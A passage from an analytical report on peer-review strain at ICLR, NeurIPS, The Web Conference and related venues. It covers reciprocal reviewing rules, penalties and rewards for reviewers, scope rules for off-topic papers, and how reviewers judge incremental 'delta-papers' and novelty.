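|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Assumption for NeurIPS 2026, Arbuzov and colleagues | 250,000 | 125 |
| 3 | Assumption for ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues; average at ISMIR | 375,000 | 188 |
| 4 | Journal reviewers, *Scientific sinkhole* | 500,000 | 250 |
| 5 | Earlier estimate in *The political economy of academic publishing* | 625,000 | 313 |
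| 7.35 | Austrian social scientists, same source | 919,000 | 460 |

All of the survey figures are people's recollections of their own work. ISMIR is the closest match to ICLR because it is also a computing conference with volunteer reviewers and a fixed deadline, so its figure of three hours is a reasonable one to use. The totals exclude the time reviewers spend on rebuttals and discussion, and all work by area chairs.

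The workload is modest for one person, since four reviews at three hours each take a day and a half. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that journal reviewing took more than 100 million hours in 2020, and the first round of ICLR 2027 comes to less than 0.4% of that. The ICLR hours are hard to supply because one research field has to find them all within a few weeks, and then do the same for NeurIPS, ICML and other conferences.

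### Reciprocal reviewing

Large conferences no longer rely on goodwill to fill the pool. Most now have some form of reciprocal reviewing, a rule that those who submit papers must also supply a reviewer. ICLR set out the following procedure for 2027:

1. ICLR checks the authors' OpenReview profiles to see who is qualified to review, which requires at least one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal. The 2026 list covered ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML and equivalent journals. The 2027 list adds the main venues in language processing, computer vision, robotics and general AI.
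2. After the abstract deadline, ICLR asks the authors to register as reviewers. At least one qualified author of each paper must sign up to review three or more papers, or the organisers desk reject it.
3. Anyone who is an author of three or more papers must review at least six, unless they are already serving as an area chair, senior area chair or organiser.
4. Papers with no qualified author are exempt, although a separate rule limits new authors to one such paper each.
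5. The organisers decide whom to use. In 2026, ICLR added only some of the nominated authors to the pool and told the others that their papers were safe.
6. Authors of three or more papers who have not finished their reviews when the rebuttal begins may have their own papers desk rejected.

These minimums do not quite cover the reviews that the papers need. If every paper supplied one reviewer who did three reviews, the supply would nearly match the 3.09 reviews per paper at ICLR 2027. But the ICLR chairs report that about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the program committee, which cuts the supply to 2.4 per paper. Several papers can also share the same reviewing author. An author with five submissions owes at least six reviews, while the five papers need about 15. The conference has to make up the rest by giving reviewers more than the minimum or recruiting people who have not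 submitted anything.

ACL Rolling Review once tied reviewing duty more closely to the number of papers submitted. Its *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* required each team to contribute four reviews for every paper it submitted, with no individual responsible for more than four. An experienced colleague who was not an author could review on the team's behalf. *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) then made every qualified author liable to review, which the organisers expected to reduce the average load. To qualify, an author needed two papers at the field's main events and a third there or at a major machine learning venue. A year later, the reviewer pool was again too small.

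ICML's 2026 rules are similar to ICLR's. Authors nominate a reviewer with each paper they submit, and anyone with four or more papers must serve in some role. ICML fixes this duty at the submission deadline, so authors cannot avoid it by withdrawing papers later.

Zhong calls compulsory reviewing of this kind "a slow-acting poison". Some authors contributed only a specialised component to their paper and are poorly placed to judge other work in the field. Others know they have no time this round but cannot decline. Zhong expects both groups to do the minimum that keeps their own papers safe. AAAI told its 2026 reviewers to do their best even when a paper was outside their expertise. ARR has allowed qualified authors to ask for an exemption on grounds of expertise since July 2025, but lack of time is still rarely an accepted excuse. People are free to refuse journal reviews, and a survey of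 biomedical reviewers cited in *Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (2026) found that lack of time was the most important reason for declining.

Zhong has no data on how well people perform when they are required to review, and concedes that the system would collapse if everyone could opt out without penalty. The Web Conference has experienced both the politics and the effects of mandatory reviewing.

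### The dispute at The Web Conference

Gregoire (2021) circulated *CfP*, the call for papers for The Web Conference 2022, on 10 September 2021. The conference would add all authors to its pool of potential reviewers when they submitted. It warned researchers not to submit unless they were ready to review up to six papers, and said it might reject the papers of authors who lacked the time to review or fell short of its reviewing standards.

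After members of the community objected, the chairs dropped the threat on 19 October, five days after the abstract deadline and two days before full papers were due. They announced this in The Web Conference's *Update on the Conference Review Policy* (2021), accepting that "linking paper decisions to review duties was not the best way forward". Their reply suggests that the critics mainly argued that a paper should be judged on its merits, however poorly its author reviews. The chairs answered that few people would dispute the principle, but that papers can only be judged fairly if there are enough reviewers and they can cope with the load.

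The chairs had good reason to worry about having too few reviewers. They had received more than 2,500 abstracts, a record for the conference, and an appeal on social media had produced 125 volunteers. If each volunteer had reviewed six papers, they would have written 750 of the 7,500 reviews needed to give 2,500 papers the promised minimum of three.

Under The Web Conference's revised call, track chairs who needed more reviewers could still invite authors. The conference's *FAQ For Research Authors* (2021) states that track chairs would check the experience of everyone in the pool, volunteers and authors alike. It adds that each year a "lower double digit" percentage of reviewers stayed disengaged despite repeated reminders. The remaining penalty was mild. The conference would leave their names off its published list of reviewers and might not invite them again.

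By 2025 the conference had made reviewing compulsory again, in a narrower form. For each paper, the authors had to designate one of themselves as a reviewer, who worked alongside reviewers the chairs had recruited before the deadline. This let Yom-Tov test whether authors would mark down papers competing with their own. He compared the scores that the two groups gave to the same paper, so one group's scores could not be lower because it had been assigned weaker papers. The author-reviewers gave lower scores for novelty and quality and reported more confidence, but the differences were 0.2 points or less on a seven-point scale.

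Yom-Tov thought the authors seemed to be acting strategically, but that the effect was probably too small to matter. On a paper with five reviews, replacing one recruited reviewer with an author would lower the average by at most 0.04 points. The motive is also uncertain, because authors who have just finished a paper may know the recent literature better and be harder to impress, which would produce the same pattern. The comparison is reassuring about sabotage, but it did not measure how carefully either group read the papers, which is what worries Zhong.

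### Penalties for negligent reviewers

Other conferences have since adopted the link that The Web Conference gave up. In 2025, under its Responsible Reviewing Initiative, NeurIPS could stop authors who were late with their reviews from seeing the reviews of their own papers. It had a harsher penalty for gross negligence. Area chairs and senior area chairs flagged poor reviews, such as placeholder text, even if they had arrived on time. NeurIPS then told the reviewer to fix the problem. If the reviewer did not and the program chairs confirmed it, they could desk reject the reviewer's papers.

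The NeurIPS chairs found 11 papers with a grossly negligent reviewer among the authors, at a conference with more than 20,000 reviewers. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, had rejected 19 papers for the same reason earlier that year, all of which it would otherwise have accepted. Zhong takes these low numbers as a sign that desk rejection has little effect. The penalty is so severe that chairs can use it only when the evidence is beyond dispute, mostly when a reviewer has disappeared. They cannot use it against someone who writes "needs more experiments" under every paper. If a tenth of NeurIPS reviewers were as disengaged as those The Web Conference described, there would be 2,000 of them.

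A low count could also mean that the threat worked. To tell the difference, NeurIPS would need to compare the number of late and poor reviews before and after it introduced the policy, but the chairs' account doesn't include those figures.

Conferences have extended the penalties. ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) allows the organisers to bar late reviewers from submitting to a later cycle. For 2027, ICLR treats a low-quality review as a failure to do the required reviewing, and may desk reject every paper the reviewer has written. In NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*, the 2026 chairs made area chairs subject to similar sanctions. The objection from 2021 applies more strongly here, because rejecting a paper over one author's conduct as a reviewer also punishes co-authors who had no say in it.

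Chairs can instead remove bad reviewers, as ICLR does with people whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor work. But each removal leaves fewer reviewers, so those who remain get more papers.

### Ratings, credits and cash

Kim and colleagues want authors to rate the reviews they receive, but a study at NeurIPS 2022 found that authors rated reviews as more helpful when the reviewer recommended acceptance. To limit this bias, Kim and colleagues would release each review in two parts. Authors would first see the summary, the strengths and the reviewer's questions, and would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper. They would see the weaknesses and the score only after their rating was final. Reviewers rated in the top 10% or 30% would earn badges on their public profiles. A separate score, modelled on citation counts, would credit reviewers for the later influence of the papers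 they had reviewed.

Reviewers could game the first part by padding it with praise. The NeurIPS study also found that people rated longer reviews more highly even when they contained no more information, so Kim and colleagues propose a length limit. They acknowledge that recruiting would be harder because many people would not want strangers grading their unpaid work, but they expect the rewards to compensate. The influence score has a more serious flaw, because much of it would depend on which papers the software happened to assign. To the objection that nobody has shown reviews to be getting worse, Kim and colleagues reply that nobody has shown standards are being maintained either, and they call for surveys.

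Zhong proposes a currency, OpenReview Points, that researchers could earn at one conference and spend at another. The amounts are illustrative. A review would earn one point and an emergency review two, with a bonus of three for outstanding work. Five points would excuse a reviewer from one round, 50 would get an author an additional expert reviewer, and 100 would pay for conference registration. Authors would also deposit ten points with each submission and lose them if the paper fell below a basic standard.

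A reviewer with a load of 4.2 would earn enough points to skip a round after slightly more than one round of ordinary reviewing. At that rate, points would mostly let people choose when to review, and the total number of reviews would grow only if the scheme attracted people who do not review now. Zhong hopes it would, especially researchers who have more time because they have no paper under review.

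Several objections concern fairness and abuse. Researchers with more free time would accumulate more points, and newcomers would have none to deposit. Colleagues with a grudge could vote unfairly on the quality of somebody's reviews. Zhong would give beginners a starting balance, require near-unanimous votes with a right of appeal, let old points expire to prevent inflation, and ban transfers so that nobody could sell points. Nobody has tested the scheme, and it works best if rival conferences adopt it together, which Zhong admits is unlikely at first. *Paying for Publication with Peer Review*, which designs a credit system for a journal, points out that credits reward people for submitting a review, whether or not it is useful.

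The evidence on paying reviewers is mixed. In a field experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*, cash made referees faster without weakening their other motives. In another team's experiment, material rewards made reviews worse. Learning on Graphs, a smaller conference, offered reviewers a monetary reward, and they named money as a motive more often than anything except interest in the topic, according to *Evaluating the "Learning on Graphs" Conference Experience* (2023). Pay was not the only attraction, since the organisers also gave almost every reviewer three papers or fewer.

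The main obstacle to rewarding reviewers at a large conference is the cost. One proposal that Kim and colleagues cite would pay up to $1,000 per reviewer, which could have cost $18 million at ICLR 2026. In 2024, ICML planned to reward the top 10% of its reviewers but had to reward fewer for lack of money. In 2026, it offered free registration to the top 25%.

### Volunteering papers for a lottery

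The other way to reduce the load is to review fewer papers. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) ask whether authors would voluntarily enter their own papers in a lottery, in which the conference rejects each entry at random with probability L before anyone reads it. They present this as a thought experiment about cooperation, not a policy recommendation.

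In their model, each paper has a true quality, and its review score equals that quality plus a random error of typical size σ. The conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, taking those with the highest scores. If only a fraction w of submissions goes to review, reviewers have more time for each paper and the error shrinks:

σ_eff = σ · w^β

The exponent β sets how strongly accuracy depends on load. If β is large enough, the conference gains more from judging the remaining papers accurately than it loses by throwing some out. Ideally, only weak papers enter, because a weak paper takes as much work to review as a strong one and has little chance of acceptance anyway.

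Authors decide by weighing their own prospects against the quality of the literature. An author with a paper of quality q, who enters the lottery with probability p, gets

U = b(1 − Lp)AQ + sQ − cq[1 − (1 − Lp)A]

where A is the paper's chance of acceptance if it goes to review and Q is the average quality of accepted papers. The first term is the private benefit of publishing in a good venue, the second is the author's concern for the literature as a whole, and the third is the pain of rejection. Entering lowers the author's own chance of publication by a fraction L, while the improvement in Q is spread over everyone. This is why self-interested authors enter less often than would be best for the field.

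The outcome depends on the relative weights of b and s. Voluntary entry achieves almost none of the possible improvement if private benefit makes up 90% of their combined weight, but more than 80% of it if private benefit makes up 10%. A conference full of people who need publications for a job is probably closer to the 90% case.

The model also relies on a very strong link between load and error. Tang and colleagues mostly set the exponent β to 8. With L at 10% and every author entering, the error falls by 57%, since 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. Applying the same exponent to the 32% rise in papers per reviewer at ARR between January and May 2026 would make the error nine times as large, which is hard to believe. Data from ICLR support the direction of the effect, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little evidence to set the values precisely. They also assume that authors know how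 good their papers are, but an author who overrates a weak paper will keep it out of the lottery.

Even with full participation, a 10% lottery would remove only a tenth of the papers, but the number of rated papers at ICLR more than doubled from 2026 to 2027.

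## Deciding whether a paper belongs at the conference

Chairs can also save reviewers' time by turning away papers on the wrong subject. They judge a paper's relevance, meaning whether it belongs to the conference's field, separately from its quality. In 2022 the organisers of The Web Conference listed several kinds of paper that they would desk reject, and added that the list "does not make any value judgement on the works". They suggested NeurIPS, ICLR and other "excellent venues" for general machine learning papers. A sloppy study of web browsers is relevant, so it should go to reviewers and be rejected there.

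Different people apply the two tests. At The Web Conference, track chairs, who each help run one subject area, check relevance before the reviews begin. The listed factors for the final decision include originality, technical merit, potential impact and reproducibility, but not relevance. Reviewers can still object that a paper has little to do with the Web, but if the track chairs miss the problem, nobody else has a clear duty to raise it.

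Checking relevance is easy when an off-topic paper is clearly from another field, such as one on protein folding. It is harder when many papers come from adjacent fields such as machine learning, whose researchers use the same datasets, methods and vocabulary as Web researchers. A chair then has to work out what question the paper answers, which may not be clear from the title and abstract. In 2025, The Web Conference had ten research tracks with two chairs each. If they had shared the 2,496 full papers equally, each would have had about 125 to check. Yom-Tov does not break down the 434 desk rejections by reason, so the relevance test could have removed up to 17% of full papers.

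### The rule and three invented papers

The Web Conference's *Call for Research Tracks* for 2026 requires authors to explain on the first page how their work is relevant to the Web and to their chosen track. Track chairs desk reject papers as out of scope if they "merely use a Web artifact" without answering a research question about the Web. An artifact can be a dataset, a social network or an application programming interface (API), which software uses to request data or services from a website. A typical paper should focus on the Web as a technical infrastructure, the Web as a social and economic system, the Web's impact, or wider and fairer access to it.

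Almost everyone who studies the Web uses its data, so the rule depends on the word "merely". The Web Conference's *CFP Web Mining and Content Analysis Track* for 2023 gives two examples. A paper that speeds up a general operating system is out of scope, even though Web servers would benefit, unless it discusses and measures the effect on Web servers. A language-processing method tested on text from a website is out of scope if it addresses no problem of the Web itself. One way to apply the rule is to ask whether the paper's question and conclusions would stay the same with data from somewhere else. If they would, the paper merely uses the Web.

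Suppose researchers design a new graph neural network, a model that learns from items and the links between them. They show that it predicts missing links in a social-media dataset better than older models. They could have made the same point with molecules or road maps, so the paper is out of scope. To be in scope, it would have to study something particular to social networks, such as fake accounts, and test how well the model handles it. The chairs have tightened the graph track's wording for papers like this one. In 2025 the track's topics included "multi-relational graph analysis", with no mention of the Web, but in 2026 all eight topics specified Web-related graphs.

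Suppose another team audits a search engine by sending it the same election queries from many cities and comparing which news sites it favours. The team may collect its data through the engine's API, which is a Web artifact, but it is studying how the engine behaves, so the paper is in scope. The conference's Responsible Web track lists audits of Web platforms among its topics. If the team had tried only ten queries, the paper would still be relevant, but reviewers could reject it for weak evidence.

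Papers on language models trained on Web text are the hardest to judge. If a team trains a general model on billions of web pages and tests it on school exams, it has used the Web only as a supply of text, so the exclusion seems to apply. But since 2025 the Web mining track has listed "large pretrained models with web data" as a topic, which the team could cite in its defense. The exclusion should still take precedence, because it covers every submission, while the topics mainly help authors choose a track. The team would have a much stronger case if it studied how AI-generated pages in the training data affect the model, or how website owners can keep their pages out of that data.

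### How the wording changed

The Web Conference's *Instructions for Authors* for 2020 contained no such exclusion and invited authors who were unsure about "topical fit" to contact the chairs. The organisers included the exclusion in their call for the 2022 conference, where they reminded authors that "this is a conference about the Web" and warned that papers merely using a Web artifact would "not be considered". They issued this call in September 2021, so they were already worried about papers from neighbouring fields more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

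In 2023, The Web Conference's *Research Tracks Final Call For Papers* made desk rejection with minimal feedback the explicit penalty for irrelevant papers. It also began requiring the first page to show how the paper connected to its chosen track. A year later, The Web Conference's *Call for Papers* moved the rule into a separate paragraph titled "Relevance" and required authors to state the connection clearly. The chairs have kept that paragraph almost word for word in every call since, including the one for 2027.

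Individual tracks have sometimes combined relevance with other criteria for desk rejection. In its *1st CFP*, The Web Conference's 2023 crowdsourcing track listed papers for desk rejection if they were unrelated to the Web or if they applied known methods in standard ways without improving them. The second criterion concerns novelty, which reviewers normally judge.

The exclusion has stayed the same, but the list of welcome subjects has grown. The 2027 conference has 12 research tracks, up from ten, and all of them list topics involving AI agents, software that can browse, negotiate or buy things on a person's behalf. In 2026 only two tracks mentioned such agents. Many of these papers will clearly be about the Web, such as those on how websites should identify agents. Others will test how well a language model plans a long task and use websites only as the setting for the test. Chairs will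 probably see more borderline cases as a result.

### The conference as a common resource

Gutierrez and Hernández think the conference is losing its subject despite the rule, and that the International Semantic Web Conference is too. They compare the process to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by adding animals to a shared pasture until the grass is gone.

Their argument starts with the claim that prestige attracts researchers from AI and language processing. This is plausible, and it would happen at any highly ranked conference. However, a submission from outside the field takes up reviewers' time but has no other effect unless the committee accepts it.

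The next premise is that committees accept such papers, which widens the conference's scope. Gutierrez and Hernández describe accepted papers that a reader can fully understand and evaluate without knowing anything about the Web. Web specialists who review them often have little to say. The conference's rule that authors must supply reviewers could make this worse, though Gutierrez and Hernández do not mention it. As more authors come from outside the field, more reviewers do too, and they have less reason to object that a paper ignores the Web.

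Core Web researchers then leave, and in the final step the conference loses its identity. Gutierrez and Hernández treat its focus as something the whole community shares. Each outsider gains a publication, while everyone bears the loss of focus, until the conference is "about everything".

The comparison with a pasture is weakest on control. Herders ruin a commons because nobody can keep them off it, but a program committee decides whether to accept each paper. Gutierrez and Hernández account for this by saying the resource runs out when a conference lacks clear governance and a strict definition of its scope. The Web Conference has had a fairly strict definition since 2022. If they are right about the papers it accepts, either the chairs are not enforcing the definition or it cannot exclude the papers it was meant to exclude.

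They name three other causes that help explain why the rule might fail. The first is the nature of the Web. Drawing on Herbert Simon's theory of artificial systems, they distinguish tools such as hammers and machines such as cars from environments such as cities, which people live in and nobody directly controls. They argue that the Web has become an environment where almost all digital activity happens, so researchers can present almost any work as a contribution to it. Researchers can show that a tool is better by measuring its performance, but it is unclear how to measure a contribution to an environment, or who is expert enough to judge one. They compare Web research to railway engineering, which was central in the nineteenth century and became marginal once railways were an ordinary part of life.

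Another cause is that social media companies have restricted researchers' access to data from their platforms. According to Gutierrez and Hernández, many people who used to study the Web through that data had no choice but to move to neighbouring topics.

The remaining cause is AI. Chatbots and agents now touch so much of what people do online that almost any AI paper has some link to the Web. Gutierrez and Hernández write that one paragraph making a weak connection is often enough to justify twelve pages otherwise unrelated to the Web. This is a serious problem for the first-page rule, because such a paragraph satisfies it. A chair who reads only the first page will catch authors who forgot to explain the connection, but not those who invented one. Gutierrez and Hernández add that funders and companies have shifted money and attention to AI, leaving Web research short of both.

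Some of these causes are alternatives to the commons explanation. If Web researchers left because they lost their data or funding, outsiders did not drive them away, and a stricter scope would not bring them back.

### Testing the argument

Gutierrez and Hernández call their evidence qualitative, and they do not count off-topic papers or departing researchers. Graux and Orlandi (2022), in *Through the Lens of the Web Conference Series*, provide data for a partial test. They collected the session titles from 28 of the first 30 conferences, which ran from 1994 to 2021, and grouped them by subject.

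The conference program changed a great deal. Education had seven sessions at the second conference and later disappeared. XML, a format for structured documents, was a regular subject in the 2000s but has had no session since 2010. The Semantic Web, a project to make the meaning of web pages readable by software, had up to five sessions at a conference in the 2000s. Sessions on social networks peaked in the 2010s. Machine learning, neural networks and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent items) were among the last subjects to get their own sessions. Search and security remained regular subjects throughout.

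The late arrival of machine learning is consistent with the claim that AI researchers moved into the conference, but session titles are not enough to confirm or refute it. A session on neural networks might contain papers about detecting fake reviews on shopping sites, which are clearly relevant, or papers that could have appeared at any AI conference. The data also end in 2021, before the exclusion took effect and before language models became a dominant subject.

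Graux and Orlandi found that the number of people with a paper in the main proceedings rose from 452 in 2016 to 1,519 in 2021, while the number of papers rose from 127 to 363. Either an influx of outsiders or growth in Web research would produce this pattern. They also found that about 74% of authors since 2001 had published only one paper in the main proceedings. The conference has therefore long depended on people who appear once, although some of them were recent authors who may have returned since. The 74% figure cannot show whether regulars are leaving.

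To test whether the conference's scope has widened in the way Gutierrez and Hernández describe, several Web researchers could apply the "merely use" rule to random samples of accepted papers from, say, 2015 and 2025, with the dates hidden. A higher share of failures in the later sample would mean that it had. To test whether core researchers are leaving, someone could check where the conference's regular contributors from the 2000s publish now.

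### The case for a loose scope

One objection to Gutierrez and Hernández is that subjects change, and a conference that strictly enforces its scope can miss new ones. In 1994 nobody could have submitted a paper on social media. According to Graux and Orlandi, the second most cited paper at the conference since 2001 is a 2010 study of whether Twitter was a social network or a news medium. Organisers who had limited the scope to the documents and protocols of the early Web would have rejected it.

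The current rule would not exclude that study, since its question is about a Web platform. The rule is much stricter about general methods. The fourth most cited paper on the same list, published in 2015, introduced LINE, a technique for representing large networks as vectors, and had collected 1,879 citations by December 2021. It resembles the invented graph-network paper, so a strict track chair might desk reject it today. Publishing it at a machine learning conference instead would have done little harm to science, but The Web Conference would have lost one of its most influential papers, and its audience might have learned about the technique later.

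Gutierrez and Hernández accept much of this. They write that the way forward "cannot be nostalgic" and should not depend on a narrow definition of the early Web. They also do not object to breadth that a community has chosen, as at the separate Web Science conference, which set out to combine many disciplines. They distinguish this from a technical conference that loses its focus by accident. They ask how a conference can stay open to ideas from neighbouring fields and still have a subject, but they offer no solution.

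The 2027 organisers have tried to make room for unfamiliar work within the rule. A new track called Brave New Ideas accepts early-stage research with less complete experiments than the other tracks expect, including ideas from law, economics and the humanities. Authors must explain on the first page what is new about their idea and why it matters for the future of the Web. The track helps researchers who have an unusual question about the Web, but does little for those with a powerful general method, who still have to find a Web problem that it solves.

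How strict to be also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a chair had let an irrelevant paper through in 2025, its five reviewers would have spent about 15 hours on it in total, at three hours per review. If a chair wrongly rejects a relevant paper, its authors lose months and learn almost nothing about their work. A reasonable compromise is to desk reject only clearly irrelevant papers and ask reviewers to judge the relevance of the rest, which would mean adding relevance to the factors for the final decision.

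### The same problem in databases

Database researchers face the same difficulty. *The Cambridge Report on Database Research* (Ailamaki, Madden and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusions of a group of senior researchers who met in October 2023 to take stock of the field. Submissions to SIGMOD, one of the field's two main conferences, had risen by 96% in four years. The report describes an influx of borderline papers on AI, many of which seemed better suited to AI conferences. Ailamaki and colleagues suspect that some had already been rejected there, but they give no count of either group.

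Ailamaki and colleagues want "low-effort back-pressure" to keep reviewers and chairs from having to judge the scope of so many papers. Engineers use the term back-pressure for a signal from an overloaded part of a system that makes the parts feeding it slow down. They do not say what the signal should be. The Web Conference's first-page statement is one candidate, because it moves part of the work to authors. But authors can write it in a few minutes, so it probably discourages few of them, and a chair still has to decide whether to believe it.

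The report by Ailamaki and colleagues calls the move into AI and machine learning a defining trend of the field, and says that new tracks for such work at SIGMOD and its counterpart VLDB have been well received. Some of this research has improved databases themselves. When a database receives a complicated request, it has to choose among many ways of carrying it out, and models that learn from past requests can now make that choice better than traditional methods. A chair can ask whether a borderline paper helps anyone store, find or manage data. This question has limits too, since most AI systems handle large amounts of data, but it is narrower than asking whether a paper has something to do with the Web.

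Ailamaki and colleagues also report that excitement about AI has made graduate students less interested in databases and other traditional fields. This is another reason core research might shrink at a conference like The Web Conference. Established researchers may stay while fewer students join them, and chairs cannot correct that by rejecting more AI papers.

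## Judging papers that add only a little

Researchers call a paper that makes only a marginal advance on existing work a delta-paper, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a change in a quantity. Gutierrez and Hernández write that many papers at The Web Conference and in other disciplines are delta-papers, but they give no count. The complaint is older than the current growth in submissions. *PaperBricks* (Dittrich, 2018), a proposal that dates from about 2011, lists delta-papers among the things readers dislike about computer science publishing.

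### Delta-papers and similar-looking work

Suppose a published method sorts web pages by topic with 80.0% accuracy. Another team replaces one component, measures 80.4%, and submits a paper about the change. This is a typical delta-paper. Other work can look similar to a hurried reviewer but deserves different treatment.

If the team had rerun the original method to check the 80.0%, it would have written a replication. A replication offers no new method by design, but it is valuable because readers learn how far to trust a result they may be relying on.

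If most researchers expected the new component to help and the team had shown that it does not, the paper would report a negative result. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines require such a finding to contradict a popular belief and to be supported by deeper analysis or a proof, so a failed experiment alone is not enough. The guidelines give the example of showing that a linear classifier, which separates two groups with a straight line, cannot follow a curved boundary. This result is rigorous and important, but unsurprising.

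*Redundant publications in surgery* (Stahel, Clavien and colleagues, 2008) groups duplicates, which present the same study again, with "salami slicing", in which authors spread the results of one study over several papers. If the team reported its results for English pages in one paper and for French pages in another, each would look like a delta-paper even if the whole study was substantial. To discourage slicing, NeurIPS treats any other archival submission by an overlapping set of authors as prior work, and it may reject both papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental. In its 2026 round, ICLR learned that some authors may have submitted several slightly different versions of one paper, some perhaps paraphrased by a language model.

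Some small contributions later prove important. The new component might become standard in every later model, for reasons nobody could see from a gain of 0.4 points. The ICLR chairs acknowledge that the true impact of research is often visible only years afterwards. A careful reader can spot a duplicate but may not be able to tell a delta-paper from the first version of something useful.

### Why small advances take so long to judge

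Reviewers can often spot a badly broken paper quickly. A delta-paper takes longer because the reviewer has to find the closest earlier work and decide whether the gain over it is real, and the authors have an incentive to present that comparison favourably.

A reviewer who objects that a paper is not novel has a harder search than one who calls it novel. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write reviews, checks reviewers' statements about novelty against the published literature. It counts a statement that a paper is novel as supported if a search finds nothing similar, but a statement that a paper is not novel needs a specific earlier paper. Statements in favour of novelty were therefore better supported in both human and AI reviews. Human reviewers called the contribution novel in 62% of their statements. Some of that is surely real approval, but a reviewer short of time also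 has a reason to prefer the answer that needs less evidence.

According to the NeurIPS handbook, reviewers who criticise a lack of novelty should provide references, because vague objections are "unfairly difficult for authors to address". This protects authors from lazy reviews, but it also means more work for reviewers whose objections are correct. Reviewers also have to check dates. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so reviewers should not reject a submission because of them. Any paper that influenced the authors still counts as prior work, though a reviewer will rarely know what the authors had read.

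Software can do some of the searching. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts the content of a submission, retrieves related papers and compares them. On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, it agreed with the human reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75% of the time. But agreement with reviewers is a limited test, since the reviewers may also have missed the most similar earlier paper.

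Deciding whether the gain is real is a statistical problem. Chance enters the training of a model, for example through the order in which it sees the data, so two runs of the same method give different accuracies. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points for both web-page classifiers, and the team ran each method three times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

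SE = √(0.5²/3 + 0.5²/3) ≈ 0.41

The reported gain of 0.4 points is about one standard error. If the new component did nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 38% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.5, so the component might make results worse.

The team would need about 25 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points at the usual 5% threshold. A reviewer could ask for them, but according to the NeurIPS handbook, authors may not have the computing power for large experiments at short notice. Zairah Mustahsan writes in *Why AI Evaluations Need Statistical Rigor*, a blog post published by ICLR (2026), that evaluations often rely on a single run, which makes many reported differences unstable. With one run per method, the standard error in the example would be 0.71 points.

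This calculation also assumes that the team tried only one component. If the team instead tried ten useless components, ran each three times and reported only the best, that component would beat the original method by 0.44 points on average through luck alone. The reviewer would see only that result and could not correct for the other nine.

Even a real gain can have a different cause from the one the authors name. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of published improvements in language modelling that their authors credited to new network designs. Melis and colleagues later showed that the gains came from better tuning of the models' settings. With equal tuning, a standard design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Authors can guard against this mistake with an ablation study, removing one change at a time and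 measuring how much performance drops. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that too many papers propose several changes at once without such a study.

### How reviewers treat novelty

At ICLR, reviewers' scores for novelty closely match final decisions. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) sampled 100 papers with high scores for technical novelty and 100 with low scores from the 2022 and 2023 conferences. ICLR accepted 88 of the high-scoring papers and one of the low-scoring papers. In a similar sample for empirical novelty, it accepted 95 high-scoring papers and one low-scoring paper.

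These samples come from the two extremes, so they reveal little about the many papers in the middle. The same reviewers gave the novelty marks and recommended the decisions, so a reviewer who liked a paper for some other reason may have raised every mark, including the one for novelty.

Studies outside computing have found that too much novelty can hurt work in review. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), which reviews the literature on bias, reports that the most novel research sometimes struggles in peer review and ends up in less prestigious journals than it merits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which randomly assigned evaluators gave highly novel research proposals lower scores. But Liu and colleagues also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in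 which human assessors were more likely to select those they had rated as more novel.

The findings can all be true if reviewers like some novelty but distrust a lot of it. The way novelty is measured also matters, because a reviewer's mark records only the novelty that the reviewer recognised. If a reviewer mistakes an unfamiliar idea for a confused one, the paper gets a low novelty mark and never enters the high-novelty group. The ICLR figures are good evidence that papers fail when reviewers consider them incremental, but they cannot rule out a bias against very original work.

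Lipton and Steinhardt think the demand for novelty also encourages needlessly complicated models and mathematics that impresses more than it explains. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague told Lipton that a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. Lipton and Steinhardt also point to the paper that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem that it perhaps did not need, and other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. A strict novelty test may therefore leave the number of delta-papers unchanged while making them harder to recognise.

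### Whether overload favours safe work

The closest thing to a test of Birman and Schneider's claim that overload favours safe papers is *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017), a study of how panels at a large professional services firm funded research and development projects. Projects of intermediate novelty received the largest share of the money they had asked for. The researchers argue that a heavy workload makes panels less keen on novelty, while a mix of expertise makes them keener. In a summary for ESMT Berlin, a business school, they call the selection process biased.

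A company panel divides a budget among colleagues' projects, while conference reviewers first score papers separately and rarely know the authors. The study makes Birman and Schneider's argument more believable, but it cannot show how large the effect is at NeurIPS or The Web Conference.

Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the problem could sustain itself. Authors choose between safe work that aims at acceptance and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick judgements from superficial signs of quality. Let x be the share of authors who play safe and y the share of reviews that are quick. Then

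advantage of safe work to an author = α + βy

advantage of a quick review to a reviewer = γ + κx

In the case that worries Liu and colleagues, α and γ are negative, so authors do better by exploring if every review is careful, and reviewers do better by taking care if every author explores. But β and κ are positive and large enough to reverse both incentives. Quick reviews help safe papers, which take little effort to produce, so authors submit more of them and reviewers gain more by hurrying.

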